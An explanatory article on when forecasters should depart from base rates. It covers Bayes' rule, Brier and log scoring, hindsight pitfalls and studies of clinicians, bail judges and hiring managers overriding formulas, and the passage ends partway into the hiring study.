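# When Forecasters Depart from Base Rates: How Often Specific Evidence Proves Them Right

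## Base rates, reference classes and reasons to depart from them

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a stated set of past cases, called the reference class. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes an early example from the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board. Burgess gave each prisoner one point for every favourable factor on a list of 21, such as having held a job before. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime, so the base rate for that reference class was about 1.5%. Of the 25 men with fewer than five points, 19 did, a base rate of 76%.

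A forecaster who works from figures like these takes the outside view, which means she looks up what happened in the reference class and forecasts from that. The inside view starts from the particulars of the case. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) illustrated the distinction in *Intuitive Prediction* with the example of a new novel. The publisher has information about the case, such as the author, style and plot, and information about the class, which is how novels sell. They wrote that people rely on information about the case even when it is scanty and unreliable, and that knowing a case well strengthens this tendency.

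Forecasters depart from a base rate when they adjust it for evidence specific to the case. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman asks for a guess at the height of a woman who lives in New York City. The best guess is the average for women in the city, but it should go up if we learn that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team. A forecaster can treat a war in the same way. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock's book about forecasting tournaments, describes someone who notes that the two Koreas last fought about fifty years ago, puts the chance of a war at no more than about 20% a decade, and then lowers it to 15% because North Korea has fewer foreign allies than it once had.

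An override is a departure in which a person replaces or changes the output of a formula or statistical model. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) gives the hypothetical example of an equation that predicts an applicant named Jones will succeed in dental school. A dean's committee reads the same file and expects him to do poorly. If the committee rejects Jones, it has overridden the equation. Some clinicians say they use both methods, but that is impossible when the methods call for opposite decisions, as they do here.

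Every case belongs to many reference classes. Grove and Meehl give the example of Meehl's own chance of dying within the year. The estimate started from the figure for white men of 75, rose with his damaged heart valve, fell with his daily five-mile walk and rose again with his enlarged ventricle. Each figure was a correct frequency for its class. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 subclasses, so choosing a class is a separate judgement with its own rules.

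Some psychologists used to reject applying base rates to individuals. Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not have an 80% chance of doing so. He will either reoffend or not, and someone who knew all the causes in his life could say which. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill, whom Recht quotes alongside Allport, replied in 1952 that doctors also choose treatments by what happened to earlier patients, so if each patient's uniqueness ruled out counting outcomes, it would rule out relying on clinical experience too. Grove and Meehl made the same point with a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette, who may choose a revolver with one live round or one with five. He would consider the odds even though he will play only once. Allport was right that complete knowledge of a case would beat any base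 rate, but forecasters have only partial knowledge, so whether they should depart from the base rate depends on how much that knowledge improves their forecasts.

### The curriculum team

In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman persuaded officials at Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a curriculum on judgement and decision making. He assembled a team of experienced teachers, some of his psychology students, and Seymour Fox, a curriculum expert and dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few sample lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down, privately, how long it would take to submit a finished draft to the ministry. Their estimates ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years.

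Kahneman next asked Fox to think of other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch, and to picture them at the same stage. Fox was embarrassed by his answer. About 40% of those teams had never finished. Of the rest, he could think of none that had needed less than seven years or more than ten. Kahneman asked how the present team compared in skills and resources, and Fox rated it below average, "but not by much". Fox's private estimate, a few minutes earlier, had been as optimistic as everyone else's.

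The team talked it over briefly and carried on. It finished the book eight years later. By then Kahneman had long since left and the ministry's enthusiasm had faded, and nobody ever used the book.

The two-year forecast departed very far from the base rate and rested on the team's progress so far. But Fox had compared teams at the same stage, and all of them had a year's progress behind them, including those that later gave up. The finished chapters were therefore no reason to expect a better result than the other teams had achieved. The only difference Fox could identify was that this team had slightly weaker resources, which justified a forecast slightly worse than the base rate.

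Kahneman also explains why the progress misled them. They had written the easier chapters first, when they were most committed, and could not foresee the divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies to come. Other projects run the same risk. A builder finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. As Kahneman and Tversky pointed out in 1977, the chance that at least one of many unlikely troubles will occur may be substantial. If ten independent hazards each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A planner who considers the hazards one at a time will dismiss each of them. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), traced overoptimistic forecasts to anchoring on plans and scenarios.

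The story is weak evidence. The base rate came from one man's memory of the teams he happened to know, and Kahneman himself calls the accuracy of the result "surely a fluke". He defends the outside view on the more general grounds that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and may reveal that an inside-view forecast is far from it.

### The broken leg

The standard example of a justified departure comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared the forecasts of clinicians with those of formulas. In the example, a sociologist's equation for predicting who goes to the cinema gives a professor a 0.84 probability of going on Friday night. Nobody would keep that forecast after learning that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is immobilised in a hip cast.

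Meehl's example illustrates a serious argument for overriding a formula. A fact may be so rare that the formula's builders never included it, yet decisive when it occurs, and there may be so many different facts of this kind that together they affect a sizeable share of cases. Grove and Meehl accept this but deny that it justifies the overrides that parole boards, therapists and admissions committees actually make. Anyone can verify a hip cast by looking, and everyone knows from experience that a man wearing one won't go to the cinema. A parole board that senses a change of heart in a prisoner may be misreading him, and a change of heart is only loosely linked to later conduct. Only a count of all such overrides, including the misses, can show whether they are right more often than the formula.

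### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule states exactly how far a piece of evidence should move a forecast. It is simplest in odds, which set the chance that an event happens against the chance that it does not:

new odds = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. If the base rate is 10%, the odds are 1 to 9. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 raises them to 6 to 9, which is a probability of 6/15, or 40%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 1,000 similar cases, the event happens in 100 and doesn't in 900. If the evidence appears in 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, the likelihood ratio is 6. The evidence then appears in 60 cases where the event happens and 90 where it doesn't, so the event happens in 60 of the 150 cases with the evidence, or 40%.

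Two forecasters can take both the base rate and the specific evidence into account and still disagree about how far to depart from the base rate, because they weigh the evidence differently. If both start from 10% and see the same news, one who gives the news a likelihood ratio of 2 arrives at 18%, while one who gives it a ratio of 6 arrives at 40%. The earlier examples require evidence of very different strength. Lowering the chance of a Korean war from 20% to 15% takes a likelihood ratio of about 0.7, which treats a loss of allies as only weak evidence against war. Lowering the chance that the professor goes out from 84% to 1% takes evidence about 520 times as probable if he stays at home as if he goes out. A hip cast can be that strong, but very little of what people learn about a defendant or a start-up is.

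People are poor at this weighing when they do it by feel. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, gave volunteers short personality sketches and said that a panel had drawn them at random from a pool of 100 men. One group heard that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, the other that it held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The volunteers judged the probability that the man in each sketch was an engineer. The likelihood ratio of a sketch is the same for both groups, so by Bayes' rule the second group's odds should be (7/3) ÷ (3/7), or about 5.4 times, the first group's. If the first group says 50%, the second should say about 84%. The groups in fact averaged 50% and 55%. Asked about a man with no description at all, the volunteers gave the correct 30% and 70%. Given a sketch written to carry no information about his profession, both groups said 50%, when they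 should have kept to the base rate.

In the same paper, Kahneman and Tversky say that the less accurate a forecaster can expect her predictions from the evidence to be, the closer she should stay to the base rate, and that she may ignore it only if she expects to be infallible.

Kahneman and Tversky's 1977 report proposes a way to correct forecasts of quantities such as sales. A publisher might expect a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its kind average 4,000. He believes that, given two manuscripts, he could pick the better seller 80% of the time. Because guessing would give 50%, Kahneman and Tversky rescale his figure (2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6) and let him keep 60% of the distance between the average and his forecast: 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. They offered this as a suggestion that nobody had yet tested systematically. They accept that the rule will almost never identify a runaway best-seller,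 but answer that a fallible judge who wants to catch a few exceptional books must also call many ordinary ones exceptional.

Forecasters often use a base rate as the prior, the starting odds in Bayes' rule. The prior is whatever a forecaster believed before the latest piece of evidence. If she starts at a base rate of 10% and evidence moves her to 40%, her prior for the next piece of news is 40%, while the base rate is still 10%. The next likelihood ratio should measure only what the news adds to the evidence she has already counted.

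### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how accurate probability forecasts were once the outcomes are known. It is the average squared gap between each probability and its outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25.

If the event happens, the earlier forecast of 40% scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, which is better than the (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 for a forecast at the base rate of 10%. If the event does not happen, the 40% forecast scores 0.16, which is worse than the base rate's 0.01. One outcome is therefore not enough to judge whether 40% was sensible. Departures can be shown to be justified only as a set, by scoring better than the base rate would have on the same cases.

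Forecasters are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so that about 40% of the things they call 40% likely happen. Experts who give a range they are 98% certain contains some quantity should miss about 2% of the time, but in the studies Kahneman and Tversky cite in the 1977 report, they typically missed more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters who gave ranges for the next day's temperature were an exception, missing at close to the stated rate. Kahneman and Tversky attribute this to repetition and prompt feedback, which few forecasters outside meteorology get.

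### No-change forecasts and trend extrapolation

Forecasters often have no clear set of similar cases, only the history of the thing they are forecasting. A no-change forecast assumes that the present state will continue, while a trend extrapolation assumes that the recent rate of change will continue. If a firm sold 100 machines two years ago and 110 last year, the no-change forecast for this year is 110, and extrapolating the 10% growth gives 121. Either can serve as an outside view, because each is based on the firm's record and not its plans. Companies already use such forecasts. In McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, Lovallo includes the "momentum case", which assumes a business will continue on its present course, among the outside-view techniques that work well.

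The two forecasts can differ widely, though, and choosing between them takes an argument about the case. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people used "outside view" loosely, to mean trend extrapolation, deference to experts or suspicion of anything that sounds like science fiction. Trend extrapolation is on his list of things people call the outside view, and also on his list for the inside view when someone gives a reason for picking that particular trend. The phrase originally meant forecasting from a reference class, and he thought the other methods were benefiting from that method's good reputation. He wanted forecasters to drop both terms and name the method they were using. He was responding partly to a claim that forecasts of a takeoff to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) must rest on the outside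 view because nobody has ever seen one. Kokotajlo thought the opposite, since the outside view would be far more useful if there were many past takeoffs to count.

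## How to tell whether departures paid off

We can't tell from one outcome whether a forecaster was right to move from a base rate of 10% to 40%. If the event happens, her 40% scores better than the base rate, but a reckless 95% would have scored better still. Over many such cases, we can count how often the events happened and compare her scores with those she would have received by staying at the base rate.

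### The break-even rule

Departures from a 10% base rate to a 40% forecast break even on the Brier score if one event in four happens. Each departure improves the score by 0.45 when the event happens and worsens it by 0.15 when it does not, so one event offsets three non-events. Requiring most of the events to happen, or even 40% of them, is therefore too strict.

The same reasoning works for any base rate b and any forecast f. If events of this kind happen with true frequency p, the expected Brier score of a forecast x is

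p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = x² − 2px + p

Subtracting the departure's expected score from the base rate's gives

(f − b)(2p − b − f)

For an upward move, f − b is positive, so the departure lowers the expected score only if p is above (b + f)/2, the midpoint between the base rate and the forecast. A downward move lowers it only if p is below the midpoint. The forecaster who lowered their estimate of the chance of a Korean war from 20% to 15% improves their expected score if war breaks out in fewer than 17.5% of decades like this one.

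The table shows scores for 100 forecasts that someone moved from 10% to 40%. The last two columns use the logarithmic score, another common measure. Lower is better in every column.

| Events that happened, out of 100 | Brier score at 10% | Brier score at 40% | Log score at 10% | Log score at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.170 | 0.200 | 0.545 | 0.592 |
| 24 | 0.202 | 0.208 | 0.633 | 0.608 |
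| 30 | 0.250 | 0.220 | 0.765 | 0.632 |

If 30 of the 100 events she warned about happen, her departures paid off, even though the other 70 events did not happen. The departures were still too large. A forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21, and she got three-quarters of the improvement over the base rate that this forecast would have achieved. In general, a forecaster who moves in the right direction beats the base rate if she moves less than twice as far as she should. With 20 events, she moved more than twice as far as she should have, so the base rate scores better.

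The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. When an event happens, she scores 2.30 if she said 10% and 0.92 if she said 40%. When it doesn't, she scores 0.11 or 0.51. Moving from 10% to 40% therefore gains about 3.4 times as much from an event as it loses from a non-event. The break-even frequency falls to 22.6%, so with 24 events the move improves the logarithmic score but worsens the Brier score. The choice of score matters more for rare events. A move from 0.1% to 2% breaks even at 1.05% on the Brier score but at about 0.64% on the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes tiny probabilities for things that happen. Forecasters should choose the score before the outcomes come in.

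Forecasters depart from base rates by different amounts in different cases, so the test is to score each forecast and its base rate, then compare the averages. A few large mistakes can outweigh many good departures. Suppose someone moves 90 forecasts from 10% to 20%, and those events do happen 20% of the time. She also moves ten others from 10% to 90%, but those events happen only 10% of the time. The 90 good moves gain 0.9 points in total and the ten bad ones lose 6.4, so she would have scored better by never departing from the base rate, even though nine in ten of her departures were right.

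### Ways to misread a record

People seldom compile a record like this. They usually start from an event that happened and look back for whoever predicted it. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, journalists credited the economists who had foreseen it with superior forecasting skill. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later.

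Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated what happens when forecasts are judged only on extreme outcomes. They generated 10,000 outcomes with an average of zero, each partly predictable and partly noise. One forecaster knew the predictable part and forecast it. Another always forecast zero, like someone who never departs from the base rate. A third, the "extremist", knew the predictable part but added 2.5 to it every time. Over all the outcomes, their average squared errors were 0.67, 0.99 and 6.96 respectively, so the extremist was by far the worst. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the errors were 2.12, 4.30 and 1.61, so the extremist was the best.

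The same thing happens with probabilities. If we score only the 30 events in the table's last row that occurred, a person who always says 100% gets a perfect score of zero. We can avoid this by sorting cases by forecast, not by outcome. A forecaster's 40% forecasts are then judged on every occasion when she said 40%, whether or not the event happened.

Telling whether departures from base rates paid off requires a list of the times forecasters made them, and most public predictions are too vague to include. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on context. A forecaster whose prediction hasn't come true can also say that the event almost happened or will happen eventually. Nobody can ever count a prediction as a miss if it lacks a number and a deadline, though people can still remember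 it as a hit.

The number of people predicting also matters. If 55 forecasters each make a different bold call, and each call has an independent 5% chance of coming true, there is a 94% chance that at least one succeeds and looks skilled. *A normative theory of luck*, a review of research on chance and success, describes a model in which people win intense competitions by taking excessive risks, so beyond a certain point more success does not indicate more merit.

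Hindsight can also affect which base rate people choose for the comparison. The 100 forecasts of 40%, with 30 events, score better than a base rate of 10%, by 0.22 to 0.25. But a critic might say afterwards that the obvious reference class was a narrower one with a base rate of 25%, which would have scored 0.2125 and beaten the forecasts. As Meehl's 1,024 subclasses showed, there is nearly always another class to choose. Once the outcomes are known, it is easy to find one that makes a forecaster look good or bad, so a fair test needs a reference class that somebody wrote down in advance.

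Some records lack outcomes for the cases needed to judge the departures. When the dean's committee rejects Jones despite the equation's favorable prediction, nobody finds out how he would have done in dental school, and a judge who keeps a defendant in jail does not learn whether he would have come back for trial. The committee can discover that it admitted someone who did badly, but not that it rejected someone who would have done well. Warnings can also change the outcomes used to judge them. If officials act on a forecaster's warnings and prevent ten of the 30 events that would otherwise have happened, the record shows 20, and her departures appear less accurate than the base rate even though they were justified.

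Even a complete record can be too short to show whether departures paid off. Suppose the events really do happen 30% of the time, so that moving from a base rate of 10% to a forecast of 40% is worthwhile. Over ten forecasts, the base rate will still score better about 38% of the time, because two events or fewer will have happened. Over 100 forecasts, that falls to about 11%. If the true frequency is 20%, the move isn't justified, but it will look justified about 32% of the time over ten forecasts and 9% over 100. Ten forecasts are therefore weak evidence, and many of the most famous departures come from people who have made fewer than ten.

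### People who called something extreme

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang concluded that a correct extreme prediction may be a sign of poor forecasting ability. They derived this from a formal model, then found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters.

Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that extreme outcomes are rare, so a person who considers all the available information will seldom predict one. People who overreact to a signal predict extreme outcomes more often, so they correctly predict more of the ones that happen.

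A simple example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose outcomes average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and every forecaster sees a signal equal to the outcome plus independent noise with the same standard deviation. Half of the signal's variance is noise, so the best forecast is half the signal. This is the correction that Kahneman and Tversky recommended to the publisher, with 50% in place of 60%. A careful forecaster applies it, while an overreacting one forecasts the signal itself. Over 10,000 forecasts, about 228 outcomes will be higher than 2. The overreactor will have predicted a value above 2 in about 145 of those cases, and the careful forecaster in about 14. But the overreactor makes about 790 such predictions in all, while the careful forecaster makes about 23. Although the overreactor correctly predicts about ten times as many of the extremes, her average squared error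 is 1.0, the same as if she had ignored the signal and always forecast zero, while the careful forecaster's is 0.5.

*"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) summarises laboratory results in which people whose wild bets succeeded were remembered for their hits but were, on average, the worst predictors. Personality seemed to explain some of the wild predictions.

The survey data consist of about three years of professional forecasts of interest rates and inflation. Denrell and Fang counted a prediction as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction, and an outcome as extreme by the same standard. They then measured how often each forecaster had made extreme predictions when the outcome was extreme. The correlation between this measure and the forecaster's average error was 0.53, so those who did best on extreme outcomes tended to do worst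 overall. The analyst who correctly predicted the most extreme outcomes, six, had the worst overall record, with an average error of 41.5%, compared with 17.4% for the others.

Denrell's example of a single hit is Sung Won Sohn, whose forecast was the most accurate in the last period of the data. He was one of the few to predict high inflation when the consensus was low, and he credited a visit to a Californian maker of $250 jeans that could not keep up with demand. In the two periods before that, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. Demand for one expensive product is only weakly linked to the national price level, so the likelihood ratio of this evidence was almost certainly close to 1.

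The trader Victor Niederhoffer attacked the study on the website Daily Speculations. He objected that the data covered only three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and were already old. He also thought the correlation was built into the measure, since people who stray far from the average will naturally have larger errors. His objection to the short period is a good one. The 55 forecasters all faced the same few surprises, so their results are not 55 independent tests, and the bold ones might have done better in a more turbulent period. His objection to the measure largely restates the finding. People who habitually stray from the average have larger errors and are also the ones who correctly predict surprises, so predicting one is a poor reason to trust someone.

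The study compares forecasters with one another and measures boldness by distance from the consensus, which is a collection of judgements and may differ from any base rate. It is good evidence against choosing advisers by their most spectacular success. It does not measure how often a departure from a base rate proves right, or rule out the rare person who is both bold and accurate. Finding that person requires looking at all of the forecasts, including the ordinary ones. A *New Yorker* column that the economist John Cochrane (2014) quotes mentions Elaine Garzarelli, who predicted the 1987 crash and in October 2007 declared herself "absolutely bullish" on stocks.

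### Accuracy and the value of a warning

A forecaster with a poor Brier score can reply that accuracy is the wrong test for a warning. An unforeseen catastrophe may do thousands of times more harm than a needless precaution, so one correct warning may be worth many false alarms. Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare and extreme events, has criticized forecasting tournaments on these grounds. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, his critics Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) put his worry this way: being 10% more accurate about next year's global temperature is worth nothing if the forecasters miss a one-in-10,000 chance of a sudden three-degree rise.

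Tetlock's side answers that raising the alarm and estimating the probability are different jobs. Analysts should estimate, and policymakers should decide how high a probability must be before they act. Anyone can catch more of the real events by setting a lower threshold, but this also raises more false alarms. Better forecasters can catch the same share of events with fewer false alarms. Tetlock and colleagues give rough figures for ordinary tournament participants and for superforecasters, whom the tournaments selected for top accuracy. The table applies those figures to 1,000 cases with a base rate of 10%, so 100 events happen and 900 do not.

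| Events caught, out of 100 | False alarms by superforecasters | False alarms by ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 144 | 279 |
| 84 | 450 | 603 |
| 99 | 810 | 864 |

For superforecasters, catching 84 events instead of 50 means nine extra false alarms for each extra event caught. Catching 99 instead of 84 means 24 for each extra event. Someone who thinks a missed event is 100 times as bad as a false alarm should accept both increases, while someone who thinks it is 15 times as bad should stop at 84, even if the two agree on the probabilities.

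A precaution that costs C and would avert a loss of L is worth taking when the probability of the event exceeds C/L. Suppose a town has a 2% chance of a serious flood this year, and temporary barriers would cost $1 million and prevent $100 million of damage. The threshold is 1%, so the town should put up the barriers at the base rate, without any evidence that this year is special. An official who says 20% to get the council's attention is giving a bad forecast to get a good decision, and the bad forecast can do harm. A council that believed it would also approve a $15 million scheme to prevent the same damage, which is not worth the money at 2%.

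Inaccurate departures can still lead to better decisions than the base rate. In the row of the first table where 20 events happened, the 40% forecasts scored worse than 10% on both measures. If each event costs $100 million and each precaution costs $15 million, a planner who trusts the base rate does nothing and loses $2 billion over the 100 cases. A planner who trusts the 40% forecasts acts every time and spends $1.5 billion, which saves $500 million. But if each precaution costs $30 million, the same forecasts lead the planner to spend $3 billion to avoid $2 billion in losses. An accurate forecast of 20% would have led to the right choice at either price. The main reason to keep scoring accuracy, even when people want warnings, is that forecasters rarely know every decision others will base on their numbers.

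Taleb's case is strongest when nobody can set an upper limit on L. A yes-or-no forecast of a war or a pandemic leaves out how bad it would be, and a few of the worst may cause most of the damage. The threshold C/L can then be so low that the decision is the same whether the probability is 1% or 3%. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the methods that improve forecasts will probably help less as events get rarer, and nobody had tested at what point they stop helping. The tournaments used questions about events that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts of one-in-a-thousand events. It may take centuries to learn who is well calibrated on those.

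But a large L cannot settle the matter alone. People can tell a worst-case story about almost any technology, and Tetlock and colleagues mention genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. If the size of the imagined loss were enough, anyone could veto anything by telling such a story. Somebody has to decide which stories are too improbable to act on, which is a judgement of probability even when nobody writes down a number.

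They also ask what a prudent American president would have done differently if intelligence briefings in the autumn of 2019 had raised his probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. By the C/L rule, any precaution costing less than 1% of the loss it would avert was worth taking before the briefings. The briefings would also have justified precautions costing between 1% and 10% of that loss, but only if the departure was sound. The president would have had more reason to act on it if he had known how often the briefers had been right before.

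## Overruling a formula about patients, defendants and job applicants

A formula still produces a forecast when someone overrules it, so researchers can compare each override with the forecast it replaced. They can rarely do this when a forecaster departs from a base rate in her head. The longest record of such comparisons concerns patients, defendants and job applicants.

### Clinicians and formulas

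Meehl's 1954 book collected about 20 studies in which people and formulas had forecast the same outcomes. The formulas tied or won in all but one, and a later correction turned that exception into a tie. In a 1943 study described by Grove and Meehl, Sarbin compared college counsellors' forecasts of freshmen's grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude score and high-school grades. The counsellors had the same information, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. They predicted women's grades as well as the equation did, but were worse at predicting men's.

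In 1941 Wittman compared a 30-item scale with a hospital's psychiatric staff at predicting how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale was right about 81% of the time and the staff about 45%. Some of the scale's items were psychiatrists' own impressions, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character, so the staff's errors seem to have come more from how they combined their observations than from the observations themselves.

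*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinicians in 6% to 16%. In an earlier summary, Grove and Meehl counted a difference as decisive if it was about as large as the difference between 50% and 60% correct. By that rule, the formulas were better in 64 studies, the clinicians were better in eight, and the two were roughly tied in 64. The eight had nothing obvious in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the extra information that clinicians had in most of the studies. Experienced clinicians did little better against the formulas than novices.

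With so many ties, a clinic that ignored its formula would often have lost little accuracy, but it would still have wasted money. Meehl once estimated that deciding about a patient in a Veterans Administration case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula.

Most of these studies compared a formula with a person working alone. Someone who can overrule a formula should have an easier task, because she sees its answer and can accept it unless she spots something like Meehl's broken leg. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians find too many exceptions, and so change more right answers to wrong than wrong to right. They thought clinicians might do better by overruling formulas less often, but said that nobody had adequately tested the idea.

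Overrides often fail because the formula is usually right. Suppose a formula gives yes-or-no answers and is right 80% of the time. A clinician who reverses 20 of its answers at random will on average introduce 16 errors and correct four. To break even, she must choose cases in which the formula is wrong half the time. Her evidence must therefore raise the odds of an error from 1:4 to 1:1, which takes a likelihood ratio of 4. If the formula is right 90% of the time, she needs a ratio of 9.

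### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025) examines overrides by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The law there directs judges to release most defendants before trial and to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. An algorithm adds up points for factors such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges, then recommends release or detention. Judges see its scores and may overrule it for any reason.

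The economists had data on 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. The table gives approximate figures per 1,000 defendants.

| | Judge releases | Judge detains |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommends release | 740 | 100 |
| Algorithm recommends detention | 86 | 74 |

Judges would release 826 people and the algorithm 840, so the overrides mostly changed which defendants were released.

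Nobody can directly check whether the swaps were wise. We can see whether the 86 defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice stayed out of trouble, but not whether the 100 they detained would have. Similarly, the dean's committee that rejects Jones can't see how Jones would have done.

Angelova and colleagues got round this problem by using the court's rotation of judges. Among people arrested at about the same time and place, it is close to chance whether a defendant gets a strict judge or a lenient one. If one judge released every defendant assigned to her whom the algorithm would release, their misconduct rate would show how the algorithm's choices would have turned out, because her defendants resemble everyone else's. Few judges are that lenient, so the economists plotted, for each of the 62 judges, the share of this group she released against the misconduct rate among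 those she released. They then fitted a line through the points and read off its value at 100%, which was 13.8%. They did the same at other cutoffs on the risk score to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate the judges used.

They then compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 80% of defendants, the comparison is with the 80% whom the algorithm scores as least risky. A judge may overrule the algorithm simply because she wants to release more people than it would. If she ranks defendants by risk as it does, she matches its result, and she does worse only if she chooses the wrong people to release.

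On average, the rate of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) was 2.4 percentage points higher among the defendants judges released than among those the algorithm would have released, an increase of about 15%. The judge and the algorithm agree about most defendants, so the whole difference comes from the swaps. In 1,000 cases, about 90 swaps lead to about 20 extra people committing misconduct, or one for every four or five swaps.

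Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% did worse than a judge who released the same share of defendants at random. The second figure has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 97%. Another comparison also suggests that judges did worse than random release. Of the defendants they released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. Since they detained about 17% of defendants, this implies that only about 9% of those detained would have committed misconduct if released. The 9% is rough, because a small error in the 14.7% would move it by several points.

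A judge could object that she had a different goal, such as preventing violence rather than missed court dates. The economists repeated the comparison counting only missed dates, only new arrests and only violent arrests, and then weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. On the weighted measure, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The results also depend on extending the fitted lines to release rates that some judges never reached. When the economists extended the lines only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that point, at least 87% still did worse.

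The economists split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges' results in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise, so the differences between them were not just luck.

### What the better judges did

About 10% of the judges beat the algorithm. The data were too noisy to identify them exactly, so Angelova and colleagues estimated each judge's chance of being worse than the algorithm and split the judges at 90%. Those below 90%, a somewhat broader group than the 10%, had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, while the rest had a rate 3.5 points higher.

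The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others did, at similar points on the risk scale, and for defendants who looked alike on the factors the algorithm uses. To find where the two groups differed, the economists trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those factors alone. If the judges had followed these predictions, both groups would have done equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, while the other judges' were worse. The gap therefore seems to come from how judges used information that the algorithm lacked.

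Most of that information was on paper. The hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and judges generally decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant or the lawyers. The report included the defendant's address, whether he had a telephone, details of the charges, and any warnings from a court officer. Compared with the better judges, the weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult or flagged with warnings, which did predict misconduct.

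The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such crimes are rare, and a different judge had usually released him, so the case was weak evidence about the next defendant. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate did not measurably change. Across all the judges, the extra detentions were mainly of defendants the algorithm rated low-risk, and misconduct among those released did not measurably decline.

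In a survey of 28 of the judges about setting cash bail, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to demographic facts such as race. They were also more likely to release people under conditions such as supervision or addiction treatment. Treatment may improve a defendant's behavior, so some of these judges' advantage may have come from preventing misconduct rather than forecasting it, and the study can't fully separate the two.

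A judge's years on the bench, sex, politics and law degree did not predict whether she was in the better group. Only a past in law enforcement did, making it about 25 percentage points less likely. Both an outsider and the judge herself would have had to look at her results to know whether to trust her overrides. Grove and Meehl ask what, apart from pride, would entitle a clinician with no track record to think he is one of the few who beat the formula.

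### Hiring managers and doctors

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that filled the same kind of low-skilled service job, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. Half the workers left within about three months, so the firms cared a great deal about how long people stayed. They began using an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and encouraged but did not require managers to consider the ratings. Workers hired after a site adopted the test stayed about 25% longer.

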